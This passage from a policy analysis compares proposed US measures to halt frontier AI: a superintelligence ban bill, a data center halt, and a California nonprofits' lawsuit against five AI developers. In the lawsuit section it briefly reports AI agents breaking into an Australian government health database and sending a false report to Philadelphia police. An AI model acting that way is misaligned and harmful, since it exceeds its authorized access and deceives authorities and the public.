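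The bill's ban on possessing certain models could make enforcement much more intrusive. Schlangen reports that the bill would forbid people to "develop, possess, fund, or deploy" a system with even one listed trait, and that its criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Many people have downloaded models to their own computers. If some of these models had a forbidden trait, officials would need to search private machines to find every copy. Prosecutors might choose to pursue only companies, but the wording Schlangen quotes doesn't require this. Congress could solve much of this problem by limiting the possession offense to very large models or to people who intend to deploy them.

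A civilian department would also leave a lot of power with the president. A cabinet secretary, whom the president can fire at will, could threaten to withhold a charter from a company that refused to help with surveillance, as Anthropic did. The pause lasts until the department has a full staff and clear rules, so a president could also prolong it by leaving jobs vacant, or appoint industry allies who would end it quickly. Under the data center bill, by contrast, Congress would decide when the halt ended.

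The ban would not bind a laboratory in China. Under the September summary, American policy would be to seek international agreements and to use tools such as export controls against superintelligence abroad. Under the introduced bill, the new department would work with the State Department on those agreements. Sanders urged President Trump to negotiate limits with President Xi, who was visiting Washington that week. But the diplomacy would depend on Trump, who had just told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

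### Support for the ban, and opposition

Some of the ban's supporters work at the companies it would restrain. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports endorsements from an OpenAI safety researcher, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, and a Google DeepMind engineer, Swante Scholz. Speaking for himself and not for Google, Scholz thought the present course would most likely end in existential catastrophe.

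Food & Water Watch, an environmental group, drafted a letter for its supporters to send to Congress. *Ban Artificial Superintelligence* combines warnings about extinction with complaints about dirty data centers. This is evidence against Maréchal's view that progressives and people worried about extinction cannot make an alliance work, though it doesn't answer her concern about who would have more influence in it. The letter also uses the September definition, under which AI that only matched people would be illegal, so the group's supporters were endorsing a broader ban than the one Congress received.

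Gary Marcus opposed the ban because it would be permanent and unilateral. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, had earlier asked Trump and Xi for an enforceable and verifiable deal.

The bill had little chance in a Republican Congress. After Democrats won control in November, Casar suggested a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, and thought some Republicans might support it. Enforcing this ban could still be complicated, because inspectors would have to decide when a model stops assisting researchers and starts replacing them. They would need access to companies' records of how employees use models, but not to the public's computers.

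### The California lawsuit

On November 12, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a San Francisco court. The four nonprofits asked the court to halt AI development, which Congress had not done. They sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

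The nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). They also want to prevent AI systems from independently conducting or directing research into such systems. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the complaint calls five practices unlawful, including the development of AGI. In this respect the suit goes further than the superintelligence bill that was introduced. As of November 13, no court had ruled and no company had responded.

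Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) bases much of its case on the companies' own statements. Dario Amodei put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at about 25%. Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic accident might be too costly for the whole insurance industry to cover. The nonprofits write that the companies "are not wrong" about the danger. Bender and Hanna would dispute that, because they regard such warnings as advertising.

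The nonprofits also describe harm that has already happened. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, they cite AI agents that gained unauthorized access to an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. These incidents are probably better evidence in court than executives' forecasts, because breaking into computers is already illegal. But the incidents support an order to stop the break-ins more clearly than an order to stop building better models. A judge who wanted a remedy closely tied to the violation, as Mehta did in the Google search case, might require stronger containment and allow training to continue.

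The suit faces other obstacles. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under this law have had to show that they lost money or property. In 2023 the California Supreme Court made that easier for organizations by counting as a loss the staff time a doctors' association had spent responding to an insurer's policy. California judges have also sometimes declined to use the law to settle complicated economic policy because they think legislators should do that. They would have an obvious reason to decline a request to freeze one of the country's most valuable industries.

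If the nonprofits won, the judge would enforce the order. The companies' engineers could have to testify, and the judge could appoint experts to read code and training records, much like Google's technical committee. The Unfair Competition Law also lets a judge appoint a receiver, an outsider who takes control of a business or its property. The law's ordinary penalties are much weaker. Public prosecutors can seek up to $6,000 for each intentional violation of an injunction, counted daily if the conduct continues, or about $2.2 million a year. That amount is negligible for these companies, so the judge would have to rely on contempt proceedings, a receiver or the companies' fear of openly defying a court.

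An order would cover five developers but not Microsoft, Amazon, smaller startups or any foreign company. It could reduce funding for frontier research, but Chinese laboratories could continue their work and catch up. The defendants might also try to move work out of California, which would raise the question of how far a state judge's order applied.

CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* describes a September suit that accuses the four companies of breaking antitrust law by agreeing to slow down together. A court order to stop AI development should spare them the risk of antitrust liability for stopping.

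The Alliance for Secure AI took part in the November suit seven weeks after refusing to endorse the superintelligence ban. The two positions seem inconsistent, since freezing five companies' most advanced work would have immediate effects hardly more moderate than the ban's. But a judge can later change or lift an injunction, whereas the bill's ban on superintelligence would be permanent and could send people to prison. If the alliance objected to the bill for those reasons, its positions are compatible. It still needs to reconcile the suit, which does nothing about China, with its earlier call for a verifiable deal.

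### The five questions applied to each attempt

The table separates the data center bill's two parts because they raise different concerns.

| | Halt on data centers | Data center bill's export ban | Superintelligence ban | California suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the power? | Energy Department | Commerce Department | New AI department and prosecutors | State judge |
| Firms or people? | Firms | Mostly firms, many of them foreign | Firms, but also people who possess or fund a banned system | Five developers |
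| What justifies it? | Jobs, bills, the environment and human survival | The same, applied abroad | Mainly human survival | Illegal conduct and the risk of catastrophe |
| Can courts and the public review it? | Courts probably can; reports are public | Poorly, if the department uses its usual export powers | Courts try crimes; other review depends on the rules | A court decides; most filings are public |
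| May officials reuse the information? | The bill sets no limit | The bill sets no limit | Depends on the department's rules | Court orders can restrict it |

The lawsuit is the least securitized of the three, although its language is some of the most alarming. The nonprofits warn of the death of every human being, but they are asking a state judge to apply a business law after hearing from the other side. The halt on data centers is nearly as open to review, and Congress could improve it by limiting what officials may do with the information they collect. The superintelligence ban is harder to judge because a rule for a few large companies could become a reason to search individuals' computers.

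A critic who wants to curb American companies could support the lawsuit or the halt on data centers without accepting an intelligence agency's help. Neither would satisfy Torres, who would still have to worry about extinction caused by a laboratory in China. The superintelligence bill is meant to address that risk, but through diplomacy and export controls that the president would direct.
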